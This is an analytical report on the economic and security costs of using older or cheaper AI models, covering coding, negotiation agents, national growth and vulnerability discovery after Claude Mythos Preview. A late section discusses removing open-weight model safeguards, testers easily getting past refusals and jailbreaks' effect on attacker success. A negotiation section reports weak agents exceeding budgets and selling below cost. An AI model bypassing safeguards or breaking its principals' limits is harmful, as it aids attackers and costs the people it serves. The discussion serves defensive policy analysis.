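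Programmers may lose more from an older model, at least at certain times. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It separately examined developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, within three weeks of its release in 2025. The increase in their coding activity shrank and then levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply once Opus 4.5 replaced them. These developers had already used the tool for months, so the new model explains the rise better than practice does.

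However, no comparison group kept the older model, and the data end on 22 December, a few weeks after Opus 4.5 came out. Developers in the same study coded far more in their first weeks with a new tool and then less, so some of the rise may have come from curiosity. If the rise lasted, being one model behind was a small disadvantage for a programmer in the summer of 2025 and a large one by December, and a steady rate of 8 per cent a year would be a poor estimate of the effect of any particular lag.

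### From more code to finished products

To measure how far bottlenecks elsewhere limit these gains, Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and counted their commits (saved sets of changes to a program). Code-completion tools raised commits by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 per cent. But the number of projects people worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and the number of releases, the versions that users install, by 30 per cent.

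People also have to want the software. More new apps appeared on three of four large marketplaces after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much more finished software a better coding model produces. On a logarithmic scale, releases rose by a quarter to a third as much as commits for line completion, for the first agents and for all the tools together. If the same ratio holds between two competing models, a team whose model gives it 10 per cent more commits will ship only 2 or 3 per cent more releases, because its reviewers and testers can't keep up.

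The true effect could be larger, because a better model may write code that needs less review, which would ease the bottleneck, and because the study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use. It could also be smaller. Developers who adopted two non-AI tools made 14 and 23 per cent more commits afterwards. Developers seem to take up new tools when they are about to get busier, so some of the measured rise in releases may have nothing to do with AI.

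### What buyers pay for

Buyers' choices are also evidence, because buyers know their own work better than any experimenter does. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, reports Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue's study of OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between models. From May to September 2025, closed models accounted for nearly 80 per cent of tokens and nearly 96 per cent of revenue. They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, about eight times the $0.23 for open models. Yet open models had about 90 per cent of the closed models' benchmark performance on release and usually caught up within 13 weeks, down from 27 weeks a year before.

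Nagle and Yue calculate that customers could have cut their bills by more than 70 per cent, or about $25 billion a year across the market, by moving to open models that beat their current ones on benchmarks. Nagle thinks many firms wrongly believe that open models perform badly or expose private data. He also accepts that some have good reasons to stay with closed models. A firm that has built its systems around one model must pay to rebuild them, and a closed American model may raise fewer regulatory or security questions than an open Chinese one.

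The $25 billion estimate is probably too high. It leaves out the cost of switching, extrapolates from a service with about 1 per cent of the market, and uses benchmark scores without adjusting for open models' tendency to do worse on private tests than on public ones.

Another, simpler reason to buy the more expensive model is that tokens cost little compared with people's time. Suppose a consultant who costs $60 an hour does one of Merali's tasks, and the model reads 20,000 tokens and writes 5,000. At November 2026 prices, that costs about 36 cents on Claude Fable 5.2 and 9 cents on Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the better model saves one minute, the firm gains a dollar of the consultant's time for an extra 27 cents. For a programming agent on the example job priced earlier, the better model costs an extra $27, so it has to save 27 minutes of the same person's time to break even.

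That may help to explain why open models have since gained so much ground among developers who buy tokens in bulk. According to the investor Tunguz, by August 2026 open-weight models handled 69.1 per cent of the OpenRouter tokens that the data attributed to a named model, and closed models handled the rest. But closed models would still have collected nearly 80 per cent of the revenue if average prices had stayed at their 2025 levels. OpenRouter also attracts the customers who are most willing to switch.

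Programmers who use Claude Code mostly use its more expensive models. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* finds Opus in 74 per cent of public runs between 29 June and 23 August 2026, the mid-priced Sonnet in 25.1 per cent, and Haiku, the cheapest, in 0.9 per cent. Many users may have kept the default model. Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, is missing from the breakdown although it was on sale for nearly all of that period, so the index may not count it. If it does, hardly anyone used Fable for this work, and Opus, one step down, was good enough.

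### Weaker agents in negotiations

None of this evidence covers contests, and haggling is the easiest kind to study. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and Claude agents then bargained for them without human help. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead.

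People with Opus closed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its owner 12 or 13 per cent of that, whether buying or selling. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The stronger side gains what the weaker side loses on price, but both are worse off if they miss a deal.

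People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, barely noticed their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both parties, people gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which model had produced which results, 17 ranked Opus's higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher, a split that chance alone could easily produce. They saw the results of all four markets before they answered, while a real customer sees only one and so has even less chance of spotting a bad agent.

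Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction. So better instructions may not make up for a weaker model, at least in a friendly market.

Only the deals in the all-Opus market were carried out, not those in the mixed markets, so nobody lost real money because of Haiku. The traders were colleagues dealing in small sums. Anthropic also sells both models, so it benefits from a finding that the more expensive one does better. Haiku 4.5 belongs to the same generation as Opus 4.5, so the experiment measures the cost of choosing a cheaper model, which may differ from the cost of having last year's best one.

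In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found that weaker models lost money both as buyers and as sellers, in simulated sales of real cars, electronics and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent had a budget. When DeepSeek-R1 sold to one of three weaker models, the buyer paid 1 or 2 per cent more than R1 would have paid. When a weaker model sold to R1, it got between 7 and 14 per cent less than R1 would have got. It isn't clear why weaker sellers lost so much more than weaker buyers here, when the two lost about equally in Anthropic's market. Buyers could see the normal retail price, which may have kept even poor negotiators from paying much more than that.

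These percentages are shares of the price, and the loss as a share of profit can be much larger. Suppose a dealer buys a product for $80 and would normally sell it for $94. If a weaker agent gets 9.5 per cent less, the average for the three weaker sellers, the price drops to $85 and the dealer's profit falls from $14 to $5.

A six-month lag would probably cause a smaller loss. The worst seller was GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older than R1, and the other two were small models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The loss figures cover only the 39 products that every pair of models managed to trade. They compare average payments in dollars, so a few expensive houses affect the result much more than all the electronics.

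Weak agents also broke their instructions more often. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded the buyer's budget at a rate of 11.8 per cent and sold below cost at a rate of 7.9 per cent, compared with 1.7 and 0.5 per cent for R1. A firm can prevent this kind of loss without a better model by having ordinary software check every price before the agent can accept it. The loss from bargaining badly within the limits is harder to prevent and detect. A firm could estimate it by having both models negotiate the same sale against the same opponent and comparing the prices.

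### When a supplier cuts access

Comparing a firm's output before and after it suddenly loses a model should show what the model was worth, but the June shutdown of Fable 5 is a poor case for this method. Few firms can have come to depend on the model in three days, and no customers kept access to serve as a comparison group.

Merali's figures allow a rough estimate of the output lost during the shutdown, which covered about twelve working days. A team that had used Fable for all its work and switched to a model six months older would have lost about 4 per cent of its output, or half a day's work. A team that had to work without AI would have lost about 45 per cent, or more than five days' work. In a short interruption, then, having a substitute ready matters about ten times as much as how good it is. These estimates leave out the work of switching, such as rewriting instructions and testing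 the substitute, which could easily take longer than half a day.

Studies of other interruptions would measure different costs. OpenAI told Cursor, which makes a programming tool, that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI models on 12 November 2026. Because Cursor had time to prepare and could turn to other suppliers, its experience would show the cost of a planned switch. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT removed the leading product when there were few good substitutes, so its effects would be closer to the cost of having no AI than of having second-best AI.

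### Wide adoption or the best model

For a whole country, how many people use AI may matter more than which model they use. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain from technologies such as electricity mainly by spreading them through many industries, and that the country that leads in inventing them doesn't necessarily come out ahead. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly think that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

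The consulting experiment strongly supports this argument. Suppose one country uses the best model for 30 per cent of its work and becomes 81 per cent more productive at that work. A second country, whose model is six months older, becomes about 74 per cent more productive at the work it does with AI. It would match the first country's overall gain by using AI for 33 per cent of its work. Even with a model two years behind, it would need to use AI for only about 46 per cent.

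Differences in adoption between countries are much larger than three percentage points. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) scores 141 countries by how much of their people's work AI could speed up. The scores range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. A country that scores 0.10 higher than another typically has an adoption rate 19 percentage points higher, by Microsoft's measure, and uses Claude twelve times as much per working-age person.

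But governments can't change much of this quickly. The scores depend on what jobs people do, and office and knowledge-intensive work accounts for 61 per cent of employment in the United States but only 14 per cent in India. A country where most people work on farms can't soon make up for a weaker model by using it more widely. The argument works best for rich middle powers, which have plenty of office work where AI isn't yet used.

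Leicht and Ball write about adapting frontier AI, so they don't claim that older models are good enough. The main reply to the diffusion argument is Leicht's own point about shrinking margins. The example above assumes that a firm keeps the benefit of working faster. If its rivals also work faster and cut their prices, it keeps less of that benefit, and how much it keeps depends on its speed relative to theirs.

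Suppose that tasks suited to AI make up 20 per cent of a firm's costs, and that its staff take 4.3 per cent longer over them than a rival's staff because their model is six months older. That raises the firm's total costs by about 0.9 per cent. If it has to match its rival's price, it loses about a sixth of its profit in an industry where firms normally earn 5 per cent on their costs, and nearly all of it in an industry where they normally earn 1 per cent.

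The cheaper model's lower price may make up for this, though. If it costs a quarter as much as the best one, the saving outweighs the extra 0.9 per cent for any firm where frontier AI would otherwise make up more than about 1.2 per cent of costs. A call centre that hands most of its calls to AI might well spend that much, but a law firm might not.

Leicht adds that a country can lose from AI it doesn't use. Foreign companies that use AI well can make the same goods for less, which pushes down the prices that every exporter gets. He imagines that exports such as Japanese machines and Milanese suits will buy a shrinking share of a growing world economy. Murugan and colleagues point to losses in the money that migrants send home. Such payments from Russia are worth 37 per cent of Tajikistan's GDP, so AI's effect on jobs in Russia may matter more to Tajik families than any AI policy of their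 own government. Neither argument includes an estimate of the losses. Both also leave out a benefit, since people in a lagging country can buy the cheaper foreign goods too.

### Half a year behind in national income

The simplest way to turn a lag into a loss of income is to assume that a follower repeats the leader's path exactly, only later. If the leader's income grows by a fraction g every year and the follower is L years behind, the leader is richer by

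(1 + g)^L − 1

| Leader's annual growth | 4 months behind | 6 months behind | 9 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| 30% | 9% | 14% | 22% |
| 100% | 26% | 41% | 68% |

At ordinary rates of growth, half a year's delay costs a country about as much as a mild recession. No large economy has ever sustained growth of 30 per cent a year, so the last two rows matter only to people who expect AI to transform the economy completely. People who agree about the length of the lag can therefore disagree widely about its cost, because they expect different rates of growth.

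Merali's forecast can serve as a check on the table. Merali estimates that AI will raise American productivity by about 20 per cent over ten years, multiplying the share of tasks suited to AI (19.9 per cent), labour's share of their costs (57 per cent) and an average gain of 175 per cent on those tasks. If another country followed the same path six months late, its output five years in would be lower by about 1.3 per cent of its initial GDP. This is close to the table's 1.5 per cent because the forecast implies that AI alone will be adding nearly 3 per cent a year by then. A country that used no AI would miss the full gain of about 20 per cent.

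The formula assumes that all growth arrives late, including growth that has nothing to do with AI. If AI contributes only one percentage point of a 3 per cent growth rate, a six-month lag in AI costs 0.5 per cent. The formula also leaves out how much each side pays for its models. A follower that runs open-weight models cheaply keeps more of its gains than one that pays an American developer several times as much.

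In other respects the formula is too optimistic. With growth steady at 3 per cent a year, a follower two months behind is always 0.5 per cent poorer in this model, however long the lag continues. Leicht warns that the effects of a permanent two-month lag "could quickly compound", but the gap grows only if growth speeds up, the lag gets longer, or the leader uses its head start to gain something that the follower can't get by waiting.

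The last of these is probably the most important thing the formula leaves out. Suppose that each new frontier model reaches a firm's rival two months early, and that the rival uses the time to take 2 per cent of the firm's remaining customers for good. With two new models a year, the firm loses 18 per cent of its original customers in five years, although its lag is still two months. The rival can also invest its extra profits. If such investment makes a leading economy grow by 3.5 per cent a year while the follower grows by 3, the leader pulls ahead by 5 per cent in ten years and 10 per cent in twenty, on top of the cost of the delay itself.

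How often this happens depends on what a company secures by being first. A company that discovers a drug six months earlier may hold the patent for twenty years, and a platform that signs up most of the buyers and sellers in a market is hard to displace. But a restaurant chain that gets better scheduling software six months earlier has lower costs than its competitors only for those six months.

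## Defending computer systems with weaker models

Being late does the most harm when a rival keeps what it gains, and a break-in is an extreme case because nobody can take back stolen data. Even so, evidence from 2026 suggests that defenders with second-best models are not bound to lose. Finding a flaw is only the start of the work, and defenders share much of their software, so a fix that one of them pays for protects the others too.

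### From a flaw to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner would not allow. The vendor's own staff may find it, or an outside researcher may, often hoping for a reward from the vendor, called a bug bounty. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes what usually happens next. An outside researcher tells the vendor privately, either directly or through a coordinator such as the Zero Day Initiative, and commonly allows 90 days for a fix before publishing. The vendor confirms the flaw, reserves a number for it in an international register called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and usually publishes the entry with the fix. Companies that distribute the Linux operating system repackage such fixes for their users, and everyone who runs the software then has to install them.

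Attackers also learn about a flaw when it is published. Mosk cites earlier research that found attacks on a flaw rose by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers were already using when it became public.

Models can help with most of these steps. Stanislav Fort is the founder of AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he divides the work into choosing which parts of a large codebase to examine, spotting what is wrong with them, telling real flaws from false alarms, and writing a correct fix. Defenders sometimes also want an exploit, a working attack that proves a flaw is real and shows how serious it is. A better model does little to speed up installing the fix, which depends on whether a hospital, say, can take its machines out of service.

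### What early access to Mythos changed

Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, gave some firms a frontier model while others had only weaker ones. Mosk uses this difference to measure what the frontier model added. The data cover all 176,384 CVE entries from January 2024 to October 2026, plus 720 flaws listed only in China's national database. Mosk assigns each flaw to the firm whose product it affects. The firms with access are the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compares them with 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers, because Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025.

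The method, difference-in-differences, takes the change among firms with access and subtracts the change among the others over the same months. In simplified form, the equation is

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, the month effect accounts for changes that affect every firm that month, and β measures the effect of access. From October 2025 to September 2026, β was 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, firms with access disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than they would have if they had kept pace with the Chinese firms. For a firm that used to disclose 29 a month, that is about 36 more a month.

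The number of high-impact flaws rose by about 150 per cent, and the number that an attacker can exploit remotely without an account roughly doubled. The median time between reserving a number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms weren't just clearing out old reports. In-house teams accounted for about 4 published flaws a month at the average firm before access and 32 afterwards.

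Vendors took no longer to repair flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to them, and Mosk's data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Linux distributors still shipped fixes after a median of one day. But these figures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed or published yet. Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across the thirteen firms. Some partners are outside Mosk's sample, but the difference is so large that many flaws were probably still unfixed.

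Access also changed what outside researchers worked on. Mosk followed 7,237 who had received credit for finding a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They were no more likely to stop reporting flaws altogether. The fall amounts to only about one flaw every two years for a researcher who had worked mainly on Glasswing firms' code, and part of it may continue a decline that began before the launch. But total outside reports to those firms tripled, mostly because of newcomers.

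The share of flaws that attackers exploit can fall simply because firms disclose more of them. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change detectably relative to large non-Chinese firms. Mosk attributes the lower share to dilution. The Glasswing firms together used to disclose roughly 340 flaws a month, of which attackers exploited about 6.5, or 1.9 per cent, within three months. In April and May they disclosed about 675 a month. If attackers still exploit 6.5 of each month's flaws, the share drops to 1 per cent.

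Mosk calls the lower share suggestive, but concludes that access let defenders remove flaws before attackers used them. Nobody does seem to have used the additional flaws, but it is unclear how many of them an attacker would ever have found. If defenders were getting ahead of attackers, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. It had not fallen by the end of the period, perhaps because attackers had prepared most of that summer's zero-days before the launch. The counts are also too small to show a moderate change in either direction.

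### How much of the effect came from the model

The Chinese firms had AI too, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai that were well behind Mythos Preview on cyber tests. Mosk's estimate therefore compares a frontier model with weaker ones, which is the comparison that matters to a firm with second-best AI. A comparison with firms that had no AI would probably have shown a larger effect. The size of the effect depends on the comparison group and on what else the calculation allows for:

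| Comparison | Period | Rise in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | 120% |
| The 27 largest or best-known Chinese firms | Same | About 90% |
| Chinese firms, allowing Glasswing firms their own trend | January 2024 to September 2026 | 99% |
| Chinese firms, separating any advantage since February 2026 | October 2025 to September 2026 | 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 to May 2026 | 40% |
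| Chinese firms, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | −3% |

Anthropic chose its partners, and they may have been about to find more flaws anyway, though neither the pretend launch nor the months before the real one show any sign of this. Comparing the partners with 26 large firms such as Oracle, Intel and SAP is a stricter test, because those firms are more like the partners. This comparison shows a much smaller effect, 40 per cent, but it ends in May, before Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access. The effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller at first, at roughly 27 per cent in the first month and 68 per cent in the second, so the short period probably explains much of the difference. If any of the 26 firms were among the unnamed organisations that had access from April, the 40 per cent estimate is too low.

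The 63 per cent figure addresses another problem, which is that from February the partners could also use Claude Opus 4.6, an ordinary commercial model that Chinese firms could not use. When Mosk allows for a separate advantage from that month, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview shrinks by about half. This correction may go too far, since many partners were already using Mythos Preview in March. Still, it suggests that a firm that can't get the best model but can buy the developer's next best loses less than the Chinese firms did.

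The most serious problem with Mosk's comparison is that it can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the budget. Anthropic promised its partners up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much running them. The distinction is crucial for an excluded government, which can raise its own budget but can't give itself access to Mythos.

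Oracle's record could support either explanation. Oracle was not a launch partner. Before the launch, it disclosed about 28 flaws a month, and from June to September it disclosed about 719 a month, more than Microsoft. If Oracle was one of the unnamed organisations that joined in June, the increase is further evidence of what Mythos can do. If it was not, a determined company did at least as well with other tools.

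China's disclosure rules probably don't bias the result much. Since 2021 the country has required vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and has forbidden sharing the details with most foreign organisations. A constant rule doesn't bias a comparison of changes, but a new clampdown after April would have made the Glasswing firms look better. Mosk found no sign of one. Published flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 to 193 a month, the number that Chinese vendors published themselves also rose, and more independent researchers received credit. These counts can't rule out that the authorities kept some flaws out of every public database. Mosk also adds Russian firms, but they contribute only ten flaws, too few to test much.

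The estimates are imprecise because the group with access had only thirteen firms, one of which (JPMorganChase) had no published flaws. A test designed for so few firms gives a 95 per cent interval of about 40 to 240 per cent for the main result. The study is a single-author working paper from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. It also has no data on whether anyone installed the fixes. Access to Mythos very probably led firms to find and disclose more flaws, but 120 per cent looks like a generous estimate of the model's own contribution.

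### Can small open models find the same flaws?

Fort published a very different view within two days of the Mythos announcement. AISLE had taken flaws that Anthropic used to show off the model, extracted the relevant function (a short, self-contained piece of a program), and asked small, cheap models to assess it, sometimes with hints about what to consider. All eight models recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Results varied on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another system, OpenBSD. One open model explained it fully and another came close, but a third declared the code sound.

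A reader then showed one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this check with more models and, to AISLE's credit, published the results. Three of them reported a flaw in the repaired code in all three runs, and only one correctly found no flaw in every run. The fact that those three had recognised the original flaw therefore shows very little about their ability, since a model that called all code faulty would have flagged the original code too.

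Fort also accepts that the tests set an upper limit on what these models could find in an unaided search. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gives some idea of how much narrowing the search helped. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, had five models look for the same two flaws, eight times each, first in the whole file and then in the flawed function alone. In 80 attempts with whole files, the models named the right function as their main finding three times. For the FreeBSD flaw, the three leading American models in the test succeeded in 2 of 24 attempts with the file and in all 24 with the function.

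Giving a model a single file is also a big hint, because a large codebase can contain hundreds of thousands of files. But Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview, and it used a simple instruction, so a better-designed system might have done well with the same models. Its advice to let ordinary software pick out suspicious passages first also favors its own products.

Searching a whole codebase is harder than checking one function, mainly because of false alarms. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model catches nine of the ten but also flags 10 per cent of the sound ones. Someone then has to find the nine real flaws among about 10,000 reports. At half an hour per report, that takes about 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. If a second model catches the same nine flaws but flags only 0.1 per cent of the sound functions, checking its reports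 takes about 55 hours. The two models would look equally good in a test on one flawed function, because such a test doesn't measure false alarms.

Fort replies that a well-built system narrows the search before a model judges a passage of code, and that both AISLE's and Anthropic's systems do this. Giving a model an isolated function is therefore a fair test of the judging step, but it doesn't show whether cheap models can do the narrowing, which is where Semgrep's models failed. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes much the same objection, that the small models were told where to look and what to look for.

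AISLE's record on real software is stronger evidence than its experiment. By April, it had found more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, while Mythos Preview found one. Fort's later essay, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, uses such public credits as its main argument that Mythos was never the only way to get this capability. However, AISLE uses whichever models suit each step, and these have included Anthropic's. Its record shows what experts can do with public models and a good system, but it is little evidence of what small open models can do by themselves. The same is true of a second replication described in The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*,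 in which Vidoc Security used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the best public models of the time.

Epoch AI notes that other AI tools had searched curl before Mythos Preview did, so there was less left to find. Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. From the public evidence, Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in building exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its advantage in finding flaws is uncertain. Epoch AI thinks the model's real strengths in discovery are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. A model that can build exploits can use them to check its own reports, which would explain both strengths.

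The security investor Phil Venables, formerly head of information security at Google Cloud, told Axios that most companies can start looking for flaws with existing, cheaper models. That seems right for a company that has never searched before, because even a mediocre model will probably find something. After several searches, the flaws that are easy to find are gone, and a better model is more useful.

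### What excluded defenders lose and still gain

Organisations excluded from Glasswing still get much of its benefit for free. A hospital in Spain, for example, receives the same Windows fixes as a Glasswing partner in California. From June to September 2026, about 592 flaws in Microsoft products became public each month, up from about 100 before Glasswing's launch. For Google, the figure rose from 70 to 671. Excluded organisations also benefit when outside researchers move to the code of vendors without access.

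Nobody does the same for an organisation's own code. A bank's payment system, a tax authority's database and a railway's control software are usually closed to outside researchers, and neither Microsoft nor Google has any reason to search them. Unless their owner has access to Mythos, a weaker model is the best that anyone will use to defend them. Organisations are also exposed through products from excluded vendors, such as a router from a Chinese manufacturer that had to look for flaws without Mythos.

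More fixes also mean more work for whoever installs them. If a vendor discloses flaws at a steady rate, the number of public flaws still unrepaired on a customer's machines equals that rate multiplied by the time the customer takes to install a fix. If disclosures rise by 120 per cent, a customer that used to take 30 days must install fixes in just under two weeks to keep that number from growing. In Mosk's comparison with large non-Chinese firms, the number of flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers had not made more use of them, but customers that are slow to install fixes depend on that continuing.

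The harm from installing security fixes slowly has been clear since 2017, when a self-spreading program disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide. Microsoft had published the fix about two months earlier. The hospitals needed to install it, and a better model for finding flaws would not have helped them. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) uses the episode to show how a small attack can spread through connected systems.

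Excluded governments also have less information. Chatham House argues that most decision-makers lack the data, tools and contacts to prepare for a crisis, because only a few have seen what the strongest models can do. Software fixes spread to excluded governments, but the updates don't show them how attackers might use a model like Mythos.

### The search for substitutes

European banks and officials looked for alternatives almost at once. The Paypers' *Mistral AI develops cybersecurity model for European banks* relays a Bloomberg report that Mistral, the leading French AI developer, was discussing a security model with banks that had no access to Mythos. Mistral already helped banking clients find flaws and now wanted a version it could sell more widely. On 26 May BNP Paribas extended its partnership with Mistral to cyber defence. According to Banker.bg's *BNP Paribas си партнира с Mistral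 за защита срещу киберзаплахите* (2026), the bank's chief information officer complained that people were focusing on access to Mythos and forgetting that other companies had models too.

OpenAI gave its restricted model GPT-5.5-Cyber to several large European firms, including the Spanish bank BBVA, and offered the European Commission access. Chatham House reports that by early June the EU said Anthropic had offered it Mythos as well. These offers made it less urgent to find a European substitute, but they all depended on American companies.

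Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave the French parliament a different reason for having a substitute. Cybersecitalia's *Mistral come alternativa europea a Mythos?* quotes him as saying that France can't let Mythos scan its army's source code, because the dependence would be impossible to undo. For code that secret, France can choose only between a weaker model on its own computers and no model, however good Mythos is. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI-bedrijf Mistral praat met banken over tegenhanger voor Mythos* reports that Mensch also called the alarm about Mythos scaremongering and said that Mistral and its American and Chinese rivals could already find flaws. That claim needs independent support, because he was selling the alternative.

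In October Mistral announced version 4 of its main model. Netzwoche's *Mistrals neues KI-Modell ist riesig, glänzt in Cybersecurity* (2026) describes it as especially good on cybersecurity tests but less good at programming. If so, it may be better at finding flaws than at fixing them. Companies could download the model by the end of the month, and Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) presents this as a way for them to gain more control over their security.

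It is hard to say how close such a model comes to Mythos at finding unknown flaws. As of June, according to Epoch AI, no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code was hard enough to separate the best models. A bank can test the model itself by running it on an old version of the bank's software and counting how many of the since-repaired flaws it finds. It should then run the model on the repaired version to count false alarms.

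In the best-known Japanese case, companies got Mythos itself rather than a substitute. Semafor reported that three Japanese banks received it after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. This gave the banks a much stronger tool than anything Mistral was then offering, but it did not protect other Japanese companies' code.

### Where most break-ins start

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the danger from losing frontier AI lies mostly in the future, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. This is a general judgement rather than a count of break-ins, but Mosk's data are consistent with it. Attackers exploited only about 1 per cent of published flaws within three months, so most of the extra flaws that a better model finds would probably never have led to an attack.

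Much of the useful defensive work came from models that are now well behind the frontier. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw that only attackers knew about in SQLite, a database engine, and Google had it repaired before they could use it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that companies that monitor their clients' networks have used AI to cut investigations from hours to minutes. IBM found that organisations making extensive use of AI and automation in security lost over $2 million less per breach on average, though they may simply be better run.

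Attackers can also exploit basic failings cheaply. When Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tested public models on its simulated company network, a full attempt cost about £65. The models' activity was fairly easy to detect, but that helps only if someone is monitoring the network. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research on trailing-edge organisations, which have old systems and too few resources to adopt AI defences. They argue that a country is in the same position if its adversaries attack with frontier models and its defenders can't get anything comparable. But if a trailing-edge organisation can't install the fixes it already receives, a model that finds more flaws will only add to its backlog.

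## Using the time before attackers catch up

Attackers often have second-best models too. A criminal group that can't get Claude Mythos may still run an open-weight model some months behind it, and that lag gives defenders time to prepare. Whether that is enough time depends on how fast defenders can find and fix their flaws, and on what the attackers' model can already do.

### Why a weaker model can do more harm

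The developer of an open-weight model can't watch for misuse or close accounts, and users can often remove any safeguards it has. AISI's testers met only occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4 Pro and got past them with little effort.

A model's usefulness to an attacker depends on both its capability and how often its safeguards stop them. As an illustration, suppose a frontier model could carry out 60 per cent of a set of attacks but its safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts, while an open model could carry out 20 per cent and has no safeguards. The attacker would succeed 3 per cent of the time with the frontier model and 20 per cent with the open one. The frontier model would be more useful only if its safeguards let through more than a third of attempts. A universal jailbreak could let that many through, but the developer can fix it. An open model remains available to attackers because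 nobody can recall it after release.

The danger also depends on how capable a model is in absolute terms. The existence of better models doesn't make a hospital with an unpatched server any harder to break into. Breaking in takes a fixed level of capability, so any model that can do it today will still be able to do it in five years, probably for less money. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that attackers have been short of skilled people, and that AI that replaces them could produce far more attacks. A model's rank matters more when the target's own staff use the best models to search for flaws, because attackers are then competing with those models.

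### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Her argument depends on the falling cost of matching any given level of performance. A government worried about the frontier can watch a few developers with enormous computing clusters, but one worried about a particular AI capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to watch more people every year, and eventually anyone with a good gaming computer.

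Toner is replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models from malicious users by tracking chips, guarding model weights and strengthening safeguards. She accepts all three as ways to gain time, but thinks a permanent ban on access would be invasive and ineffective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* supports her view with the history of nuclear weapons. Controlling them took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. A published model has no such bottleneck, because copying it costs almost nothing.

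Governments and developers can give defenders more time to prepare by delaying the spread of a capability or by noticing earlier that it is coming. They can delay its spread by restricting releases, and Z.ai did so by waiting two weeks to publish the weights of GLM-5.3. They can notice it earlier by testing unreleased models.

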